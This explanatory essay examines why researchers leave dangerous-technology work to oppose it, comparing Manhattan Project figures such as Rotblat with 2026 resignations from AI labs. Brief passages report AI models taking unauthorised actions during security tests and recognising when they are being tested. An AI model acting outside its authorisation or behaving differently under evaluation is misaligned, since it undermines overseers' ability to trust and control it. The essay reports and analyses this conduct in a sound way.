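# Why researchers turn from building AI to opposing it, and what it changes

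## What counts as turning against one's own field

People who help build a dangerous technology sometimes come to oppose it, or ask governments to put binding limits on it. The best-known examples are physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, but some biologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have done the same. Their warnings carry unusual weight because they know the work firsthand and often suffer for speaking out. Their effect on policy is harder to establish because wars, elections and accidents also change it, so assessing each person's influence means asking what would not have happened without them.

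Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. By the end of the year the Germans had evidently abandoned their project. In *Rotblat Account*, his 1985 recollection, he wrote that the whole purpose of his being there then "ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and spent the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1995, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' meetings on disarmament that he had helped to start.

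Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training AI models, first at its competitor OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down or "call for different conditions".

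### Defection and its neighbours

An insider is anyone who has worked on building a technology or has had privileged access to the programme that builds it. An insider defects by ceasing to contribute and taking a stand, either by publicly opposing the technology or by seeking binding limits on it. People often do one without the other. When Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, he had only stopped contributing. The intelligence chief there forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not follow his example or argue with it. He defected after Hiroshima, when he began to campaign. Coxon stopped and took his stand on the same day, though Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he did not say what anyone was supposed to do about the danger. Coxon is therefore more clearly an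 opponent of the work than an advocate of any particular limit. Others seek a limit without opposing the work in public, and a scientist who quietly talks a government into a ban has also defected.

In everyday English, "defection" means crossing to another state. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog, uses it in that sense of Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, the British diplomats who spied for Moscow and later fled there. Joining a rival power is different from turning against a technology. Some weapons scientists have done both, and they count here because of what they did about the weapons, regardless of where they ended up living.

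Whistleblowing overlaps with defection but is narrower, because a whistleblower discloses specific wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, whether staying or leaving. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, an article in *Current Sociology*, gives the example of Susan Ray, who reported a nurse for dealing inappropriately with disturbed patients in a Canadian hospital. When she got nowhere with the hospital, she took the matter to the profession's regulator. Her complaint concerned one named person's conduct, and a regulator could check it. The article distinguishes such disclosures from protest, which can also take place inside an organisation or in public.

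By that test, "whistleblower" fits Coxon badly, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used the word in its headline. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. It was also no secret that people who build AI think it might cause human extinction, since by his own account industry leaders are on record saying so. The new information was that he had judged the risk serious enough to leave over.

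Other insiders object and stay. Two research leads at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said while remaining employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has asked for mandatory government vetting of AI models. His company continues to train them. These people are dissenters rather than defectors. If asking for regulation were enough to make someone a defector, the term would include the heads of several AI companies and be of little use. Dissenters may well have more influence than those who leave, which is a reason to compare the two groups and to distinguish between them.

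Someone who refuses to take part at all never becomes an insider, and has no work to turn away from. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa comes close to this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he was the only Soviet atomic scientist who could opt out of building the bomb without dire consequences, and even he was put under house arrest for seven years for it. Refusal can take more courage than defection, but a refuser has less to tell the public about how the work is going.

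### Exit, voice and loyalty

Leaving and speaking up are separate acts, and the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the standard account of how they affect each other. Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation declines. Exit means leaving it, as when a customer changes supplier or an employee resigns. Voice is any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs", from a word with the manager to a public campaign.

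When people exit, the organisation loses money or people, and its managers learn that something is wrong but not necessarily what. Someone who uses voice explains the problem to them, but this takes time and the speaker may suffer for it. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation after a less attached person would have left, which gives voice time to work. If a loyal member might still leave one day, that threat also gives managers some reason to listen.

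Easy exit can weaken the pressure on an organisation to improve, as it did at the railway. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained hardest if they had been stuck with the trains, moved their goods to lorries instead. The state covered the railway's losses, so the lost revenue did not force it to improve either. Managers may even like this arrangement. Washington Monthly cites Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" can have an interest in letting their most uncomfortable critics go. The same could happen in a laboratory. If the most worried researchers resign one by one, the people who remain are on average less worried and object less in meetings.

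Hirschman also saw a complication when an organisation's product affects everyone. Parents who take a child out of a bad state school still live in a society that the school helps to form, and a physicist who leaves a bomb laboratory still lives in a world with the bomb. Since leaving doesn't let them escape the product, it is mainly useful as a protest, which works only if others hear the reason. Rotblat left silently, so his departure had little effect as a protest.

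Later writers have complicated the claim that easy exit weakens voice. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article written around the book's fiftieth anniversary, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but respond less in between. The article is about voucher schemes for public services, so applying it to companies is an analogy, but AI researchers do seem to fall in between. They can find another job within weeks, yet much of their pay comes as shares that become theirs only after a set period. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Hirschman himself, in a later essay that reuses the title *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, thought he had been too biased against voice because he had treated exit as nearly effortless and voice as a burden. He had overlooked that people can want to take part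 in a cause for its own sake, which makes the effort a benefit.

*Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) states that the two are not mutually exclusive, and people combine them in different orders. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, first accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm and then, as Futurism describes it, left quietly. Coxon left and spoke to everyone at once. Full defection nearly always means both leaving the work and speaking out about it, and the person who does this loses access to the internal meetings where a quieter objection might have counted.

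### Spies with convictions

Two physicists at Los Alamos acted on their beliefs about the bomb in a way that was neither exit nor voice. Klaus Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany for Britain in 1933. The British interned him in 1940 and released him in January 1941, and that summer the physicist Rudolf Peierls took him on for theoretical work on the bomb. *Klaus Fuchs*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his later explanation: "When I learned the purpose of the work, I decided to inform Russia". He moved to the American project in 1943 and to Harwell, the British nuclear establishment, in 1947.

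Klaus Fuchs's confession of January 1950, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, describes how his spying grew gradually. At first he meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on a bomb was under way, but they wanted details, and he supplied them, mainly from his own research. At Los Alamos he gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he called "the worst I have done". At Harwell he grew uneasy and became more selective about what he handed over, and he stopped in early 1949. A 1950 CBS broadcast, reproduced in Bill Downs CBS (2017), reported that he believed Russia was building a new world and wanted to be part of it. Money does not explain what he did. He called living with two sets of loyalties "controlled schizophrenia".

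Theodore Hall was 19 when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. According to the book *Bombshell*, as summarised in The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, he wrote a description of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, and his former Harvard roommate carried it to New York. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Accounts of his motive differ. In a statement from the 1990s, Hall wrote that he had worried about "an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* reports that his Soviet contact remembered him saying that no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a thing. Hall was looking back over fifty years, and the contact had good reason to present his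 recruit as a believer. In both accounts, Hall was trying to do what he thought would make the world safer.

Neither man was a defector. They kept building the bomb while passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, said nothing in public, and sought no rule that would bind anyone. Hall's worry about a monopoly came closest to a policy argument, but his remedy was a second nuclear power. Fuchs settled in East Germany in 1959, after prison (New Historian, *USSR Denies Involvement With Spy Klaus Fuchs*, 2016), but by then the move had no bearing on the weapons. Conviction alone, then, does not make someone a defector. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) guessed that perhaps ten more Western scientists, still unknown, had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union at the risk of prison and without thought of money.

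The spies also changed policy, in a direction few opponents of the bomb would have wanted. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. It is uncertain whether the case affected that order. Six weeks later Truman ordered an all-out programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced this second order.

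### Pausing and going back

Some scientists stop their work, ask others to stop, and later resume. The main example is the biologists who called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. They met both parts of the definition while they held back their own work and pressed for rules that would cover everyone, and resuming work under those rules does not change that. Their defection was temporary and limited to one kind of experiment.

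Pausing work to find a fault does not by itself count as turning against one's field. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan reported that OpenAI nevertheless began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

### What building means at a frontier lab

It takes more explaining to say who is building AI than who is building a bomb. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A language model starts out as billions of adjustable numbers that encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the lab's computers have the model predict each next word in enormous quantities of text, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. After enough repetitions,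 the model can write, program and solve problems. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself. Engineers don't write these abilities in by hand, and they can't easily tell from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

Coxon specialised in pretraining. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* gives the aim of pretraining as "to raise raw capability". That makes it a clear case of capability work, which is research that makes a technology more powerful, as opposed to research on its safety or effects.

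The labs increasingly use AI for this research too. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since joined Anthropic, had an AI coding agent test and adjust one small language model for two days on its own. Recursive self-improvement is the same idea at full scale, with AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors, which then do the same. People who work on it worry that progress could become too fast for humans to check, and that a flaw in one generation could pass into the next because the flawed system would design its successor.

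Existing checks are already weak. Marks wrote that researchers' methods can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, and Coxon told Axios that models can tell when they are being tested and reason about it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favours voluntary slowing and binding rules. He also expects that more powerful AI will be needed to make future AI safe. He and Coxon disagree largely over this, since it would mean relying on systems whose reliability is in doubt.

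Safety researchers are harder to classify, because they work inside AI companies on preventing harm. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the "world is in peril". He was an insider even though his job was safety. Safety work also helps a lab sell its models, so a safety researcher who leaves does withdraw some support for building AI. But Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reported that the peril in his letter came from a series of connected crises, including bioterrorism. He also said that he was proud of what he had done at the company, and he planned to explore a poetry degree. He left with a warning, which falls short of opposing the technology or seeking limits on it. A safety researcher who left and then campaigned for a binding rule would be a defector. Listeners might still discount that testimony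 a little compared with a pretraining researcher's, because worrying about the danger had been the safety researcher's job, while the pretraining researcher is speaking against the value of their own past work.

### The cases in order of date

- 1944: Joseph Rotblat leaves the atomic bomb project.
- 1945–46: After petitions against using the bomb go unheeded, its scientists form the groups that, as Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* relates, became the Federation of American Scientists.
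- 1969: President Nixon ends the US biological weapons programme; the biologist Matthew Meselson had advised against it in private.
- 1974–75: Molecular biologists pause some recombinant DNA experiments and draw up safety rules.
- 1989 and 1992: Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek bring knowledge of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme to Britain and the United States.
- 2018–24: Staff at Google, and later at OpenAI, put pressure on their employers.
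- 2023: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, begin to warn publicly against its dangers.
- 2026: Researchers at the frontier labs resign in public and sign open letters.

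## Why insiders leave

Most people can go on building a dangerous technology as long as they believe it serves a purpose, the danger is tolerable, and the people in charge will handle it responsibly. Insiders tend to leave when one of these beliefs fails. Rotblat left the bomb project because its purpose had lapsed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to believe AI was much more dangerous than they had thought, and several researchers have left AI companies they no longer trusted. Their reason for leaving can affect what insiders ask for afterwards. Someone who has lost faith in one company may want a regulator to watch it, while someone who thinks the technology itself is uncontrollable is more likely to want limits on everybody.

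### When the purpose lapses

Rotblat had scruples about the bomb before any project to build it existed. Early in 1939, in Warsaw, he found by experiment that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons can split more atoms, and he calculated that this chain reaction could take less than a millionth of a second and cause a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German physicists would not share his scruples.

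That August Rotblat asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on it. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the calculations and refused to advise him, but said he would not do such work himself. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, records Rotblat telling this story to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989. Germany invaded Poland days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool, where he had a research post. His wife, Tola, had been too ill to travel with him, and he never saw her again.

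The invasion settled the question for Rotblat. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so Britain needed one too. He later said this argument had allowed him "to still my conscience". He took the idea to James Chadwick, the head of physics at Liverpool, who gave him two assistants and use of the laboratory's particle accelerator. Rotblat's argument gave him no reason to build a bomb if the Germans were not building one.

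At Los Alamos, Rotblat began to doubt that Germany could build a bomb. The Americans were spending enormous sums and still had basic problems to solve, so he thought it unlikely that Germany, with a war on its hands, could do better. Then, in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole American project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. By Rotblat's account, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was appalled. The Soviet Union was an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He admitted he could not vouch for the exact words, and when he spoke to Sherwin he remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project rather than the real one. The substance is believable either way, because Groves testified under oath in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about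 two weeks after he took charge.

Rotblat also began to worry about a nuclear arms race between East and West, which the Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw. Rotblat had a special radio, and Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news. Bohr sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race. Until then Rotblat had hardly considered what the bomb would do to the world after the war.

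Rotblat kept working anyway, because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. He told Sherwin that he decided to leave in October 1944, when Chadwick arrived from Washington with intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb. In a 2005 e-mail to The New York Review of Books, he again said that the dinner had shocked him but the news about Germany made him leave.

When Chadwick passed on the request to leave, the intelligence chief, Captain Peer de Silva, produced a thick dossier on Rotblat. Army agents believed that he planned to return to England, fly to Poland and parachute into Soviet-held territory with the secrets of the bomb. His supposed contact in Santa Fe was Elspeth Bobbs, a deaf young woman who had grown up in England. He visited her on most Saturdays. "Who has ever heard of a deaf Mata Hari", she asked in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's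 *Elspeth Bobbs’s Interview* in 2017. The visits broke a security rule, although Chadwick had allowed them. Rotblat could disprove the agents' invented claims because they included dates and places, and he could show that he had been elsewhere.

De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted on silence. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, and they gave him a farewell party without learning the reason.

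### What Rotblat left out

Rotblat first published this story in 1985, forty years after the events, and only because an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pressed him to write it. His biographer, Andrew Brown (2025), wrote in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than that "moralistic account", though "no less noble". Brown had described the complications at a 2012 meeting, which the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) wrote up the next day in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. In Brown's view, Rotblat's superiors pushed him out of the project.

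The argument rests on Rotblat's citizenship. The Americans had required everyone in the British team to be a British subject. Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship because he meant to go home after the war, and Groves made an exception for him at Chadwick's request. Groves disliked such exceptions because he did not want people who knew how to build the bomb scattering across the world. Late in 1944 he quarreled with the British over this, when several French scientists who had been working on the Canadian side of the project wanted to visit liberated Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Brown argued that it suited Chadwick to calm the Americans by removing the non-British members of his team, including Rotblat.

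Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return, according to a letter Brown quotes, partly because Rotblat knew so much about the equipment at Los Alamos. Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, adds that he went back with instructions to restart the Liverpool accelerator. For some years he continued to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's own atomic programme. So leaving in December 1944 did not end his connection to atomic work. This does not contradict his stated reason for leaving, that he objected to building this bomb once Germany had none. He turned to medical physics and to campaigning only after Hiroshima.

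Whether Rotblat chose to leave or was forced out depends largely on dates. Wellerstein notes that the row over the French scientists surfaced in December. If Rotblat was right that he heard the news about Germany in October and asked to leave a few days later, his request came first, and the row can only have made it easier to grant. But Sherwin doubted the October date, because the American mission searching Europe for evidence of a German bomb did not have its proof until later. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, wrote that Groves himself became convinced at the end of November or the start of December. Rotblat insisted on October and said that Chadwick heard such things before others did. If he was wrong by six weeks, his request coincided with the row, and the dates cannot show whether he left by choice.

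Rotblat also remembered that Chadwick at first tried to dissuade him, for fear of trouble with the Americans. That would suggest Chadwick did not want him gone, but Rotblat is the only witness to it. Bobbs offers some independent support for Rotblat's wish to leave. She remembered that he disliked the work and told her he would leave as soon as he could, although she was speaking 73 years later and knew how the story had been told since. Most likely, Rotblat did want to go, and Chadwick had his own reasons for letting him.

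His memory was fallible on smaller matters. In 1985 he wrote that a box holding all his documents had vanished from a train on his way home, but many of his personal papers from Los Alamos are now in an archive in Cambridge. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) points to inconsistencies between his papers and his account. He acknowledged the larger omissions, writing that he had left out the personal elements of the story but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". The most obvious omission was Tola. Chadwick had suggested worry about her as the cover story, and Rotblat told Sherwin that it was partly true.

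### When beliefs about the danger change

Rotblat had always thought the bomb was dangerous, but he changed his mind about whether anyone needed it. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, spent decades working on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, before they decided that it might threaten humanity.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He told The New York Times that he had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake human intelligence, and that he no longer thought it would take so long. He explained why to MIT Technology Review that week. For most of his career he had assumed that the brain learned better than any computer program, so making programs more like brains would improve them. Large language models made him doubt this. A brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models then had perhaps one trillion, yet a model could hold far more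 general knowledge than any person. He inferred that backpropagation, which traces a network's errors backwards and adjusts each connection to reduce them, might be a better way of learning than whatever the brain does.

Hinton addressed the obvious objection that a model needs vastly more text than a person could ever read. He said the fair comparison is with a model that has already had its basic training, since a person also brings years of learning to any new task. Such a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples. His second reason, which does not depend on this comparison, was that identical copies of a digital model can study different material and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the changes to their connections. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which is very slow.

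These reasons to fear AI do not by themselves explain why Hinton left his job. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he could have reached the same conclusions about AI at 50 and stayed.

Bengio's account focuses more on why he had resisted the arguments than on the arguments themselves. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this "motivated reasoning", meaning that he believed whatever let him continue work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution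 before it arrived.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the first of those beliefs hard to keep. He saw that the field was much closer than he had assumed to building very capable systems that nobody knew how to control. With the danger no longer remote, he was also much less comfortable trusting that somebody else would fix it in time. He thought of his children and grandchildren, and decided to devote his life to reducing the risk.

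Bengio's explanation is unusually candid, since he admits that the arguments had been available to him for years. It also had a practical aim, which was to persuade researchers to leave the frontier labs. He said that LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to build safer AI, needed people like them. A story about an eminent scientist who realizes he has been fooling himself is well suited to that aim. That does not make it false, but it is a reason to check what he was saying at the time. ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation either. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, saw the same systems and remained unconvinced that they were leading to catastrophe.

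### When trust in the employer breaks

An insider may also leave because they have lost trust in their employer. They may have come to believe that the organisation will not keep its promises, tell the truth about its work or put safety ahead of its other interests. Their view of the technology need not have changed, and they may even go on to build it elsewhere. The main AI cases are the departures of Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and others from OpenAI in 2024, and of Coxon from Anthropic and David Robinson from OpenAI in 2026.

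### What research on leaving adds

The sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, studied how people leave a role that has defined them. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988) she interviewed 185 people, including former nuns, doctors, convicts and alcoholics, as well as divorced men and women. She found a common sequence. People begin to doubt, often over something small, and then look at the alternatives, sometimes without admitting it to themselves. Then they reach a turning point, and finally they have to build an identity as someone who used to be something else.

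The turning points Ebaugh described were sometimes major events and sometimes trivial last straws. They helped people resolve their inner conflict and gave them a reason they could announce to others. This suggests some caution about departures that seem to have one dramatic cause. Rotblat's doubts went back to 1939 and grew from the day he reached Los Alamos. Chadwick's news may have decided the matter, but Rotblat was already unhappy and had always intended to return to Europe. Bengio's letter similarly describes years of half-suppressed doubt before ChatGPT.

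The weakness of Ebaugh's design is that she interviewed only people who had left. Plenty of others presumably have the same doubts, consider the same alternatives and stay, so her stages describe how people leave but don't show which doubters will leave.

Research on whistleblowing can come closer to answering that question because it compares people who spoke up with people who saw something wrong and did not. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli treated whistleblowing in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) as a series of decisions. An employee has to conclude that something is wrong, judge it serious enough to act on, and then weigh the chance that reporting it will do any good against the risks. In several studies, they used a 1980 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board. About 45 per cent of respondents had seen waste or wrongdoing in the previous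 year, and some 70 per cent of that group had not reported it. Employees were more likely to report what they had seen if they thought it serious and had direct evidence.

Surveys like this also depend on what people choose to say about themselves. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples totalling nearly 19,000 people. Personal traits, working conditions and the nature of the offence were all better predictors of whether people said they would blow the whistle than of whether they did. So even if many researchers at a laboratory say they would resign over safety, few may do so.

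The finding about evidence fits Rotblat rather well. He told Sherwin that Chadwick gave him intelligence that other scientists did not have. On an earlier visit, Chadwick had asked him whether the Germans could be preparing to shell London from the French coast with radioactive material, and he had calculated that they could not make enough. He knew more than most of his colleagues about how little there was to fear from Germany. He also thought he felt more responsible than they did, because he had started his part of the work himself while others had been recruited. An AI researcher who fears a future catastrophe has no comparable intelligence report. The evidence is a forecast about which equally expert colleagues disagree, and according to the whistleblowing findings, that should make people slower to act.

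### Telling the reasons apart

The three reasons overlap. Groves's remark at dinner undermined the purpose of the bomb as Rotblat understood it, but it could equally have destroyed his trust in Groves, who ran the project. A researcher who decides that AI is more dangerous than they had thought will also expect more of an employer, and may stop trusting a company that has not changed. Coxon's fear that competition would later push Anthropic to cut corners is both a belief about the danger and a complaint about the company.

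Timing helps to separate them. If Groves's remark had been enough, Rotblat would probably have asked to leave in the spring of 1944. His accounts from 1985 to 2005 differ in detail but agree that he waited until he heard about Germany. It also helps to ask who had no other reason to leave. Bengio was a university professor with no AI company to fall out with, so his change of mind in 2022 is the clearest case of a belief about danger changing someone's position. His distrust of the companies' leaders is prominent in the 2026 letter, but he dates his change of course to ChatGPT. Hinton is harder to place because he changed his mind, wanted to speak freely and was ready to retire within the same few months.

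An employer's explanation for a departure is no more reliable than that of the person who left. Rotblat agreed on the official reason for his departure with Chadwick, his superior, and nobody published a fuller one for four decades. The best evidence is what a person wrote or said before leaving, when they did not yet have a decision to defend. For Rotblat in the autumn of 1944, we have only his and Bobbs's recollections.

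## Why most insiders stay

In his 1985 account, Rotblat asked why so few of his colleagues had left the bomb project as he did. Many of them had also joined because of Germany. He could not ask them when he left, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones.

The reason Rotblat heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the end of the war, because the bomb might end the fighting with Japan quickly and save many American lives. Some agreed with Rotblat that the work should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. He thought all of these people had a social conscience, but that they were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, "were quite content to leave it to others" to decide what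 became of their work.

Rotblat was not a neutral judge of the people who stayed, but some of them said much the same about themselves. Word and Silence (2019), a blog that collects their recollections, quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, saying that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they do it first and argue about it afterwards. The physicist Victor Weisskopf said that the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind". Some who stayed had no doubts to suppress. Asked whether he regretted his part, Harold Agnew, who later ran Los Alamos, answered "Are you kidding? No way!", according to the San Diego Reader.

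Robert Wilson is harder to explain, because he had doubts and acted on them. He had been a pacifist before the war, and he headed the research division at Los Alamos. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he remembered Oppenheimer warning him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers. Wilson held it anyway, and about twenty people came to a laboratory building to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

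Oppenheimer came too, and dominated the discussion. The conference to found the United Nations was due to open in San Francisco on 25 April. He argued that if the delegates knew nothing about the bomb, they would design a peace that took no account of it. The scientists also suspected that the army would want to keep the bomb secret after the war. They agreed to finish it and demonstrate it. This was a serious argument, but it applied only until the conference ended. The conference was over before the laboratory tested its first bomb on 16 July, but the work continued.

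Wilson later said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany fell, and could not understand why he had not. He said that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he and his colleagues had worked like automatons. Because of the order to keep quiet, he did not know of anyone who had left, even though Rotblat had gone only weeks or months before Wilson's meeting.

### The race argument

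Many of these scientists had started with a much better reason than curiosity. The physicist Otto Frisch realised in 1940 that a bomb might be possible, and carried on because some Germans had very probably had the same idea. This is the race argument, that we must keep building because otherwise a less responsible rival will get there first. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, applied it to AI in September 2026, saying of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

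The argument holds only if a rival is close, the rival is worse, our lead reduces the danger, and we will stop in time.

**A rival is close.** Sometimes the supposed rival is not racing. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two people who learned this too late. One was the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Yet in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic project, because they feared that Germany was ahead. In June 1942 the Germans decided against a full-scale effort. Their physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. The Americans kept racing Germany for more than two years after that decision.

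Daniel Ellsberg, who later became a whistleblower, made a similar mistake at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. According to secret estimates in 1958, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could take off. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks and turned down RAND's generous pension because he did not expect to live long enough to collect it. A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. He later wrote that his security clearances "had been my undoing". He had believed he was in a race because of secret intelligence, which was also how Rotblat learned that his own race was over.

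Readers of the essay objected that this was hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb, and Hitler with a monopoly on it would have been a catastrophe. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but he was troubled that better information could have corrected them sooner and that the build-up continued even after that information arrived. Another reader pointed out that two hand-picked cases cannot show that people usually overestimate their rivals. The Americans had also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its own bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant the stories as a warning to check, and he accepts that some races are real in a version of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

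The leading AI companies are clearly close to one another, but it is uncertain whether the others would keep going if one stopped. Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic say they want limits on everyone, so part of the race may come from what each company expects the others to do. But their statements are weak evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

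**The rival is worse.** This argument was hard to dispute when the rival was Hitler, but it is much less clear among AI companies. Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously, according to former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, now says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Each American company, Bengio observes, claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, but at most one of these claims can be true.

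Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit in the summer of 2026, saw a conflict of interest in how the company's staff judge its competitors. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it becomes to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Its staff therefore have a reason to think badly of competitors regardless of what they do.

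**Our lead reduces the danger.** The danger of an atomic bomb depends heavily on who has it, but who builds a very capable AI system matters much less if nobody can control it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares the companies to cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses that may contain treasure or soldiers, before their enemies can. The fact that rivals are building such systems is a poor reason to want the most capable one.

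That comparison leaves out the possibility that a careful builder can affect what is inside the horse. Anthropic argues that it can, and that its commercial success will make other companies compete on safety too, which it calls a "race to the top". Zarkesh credits the company with setting useful precedents, but thinks it has also sped up the race. Its progress put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers could learn from its models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The United States also struggled to keep its lead on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after the war, with a great deal of help from spies in the American project.

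**We will stop in time.** Los Alamos is a bad precedent for this, since the laboratory kept working after the German threat had gone. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own under certain conditions, but has since withdrawn the promise. Zarkesh describes a longer drift, in which the company was at first unsure whether to do capability work at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

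The companies have nevertheless slowed down at times. Besides the pauses over security incidents, Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capability work to safety. The companies gave something up by taking these steps, which makes the steps better evidence than a promise, though they fall far short of dropping out.

### What leaving subtracts

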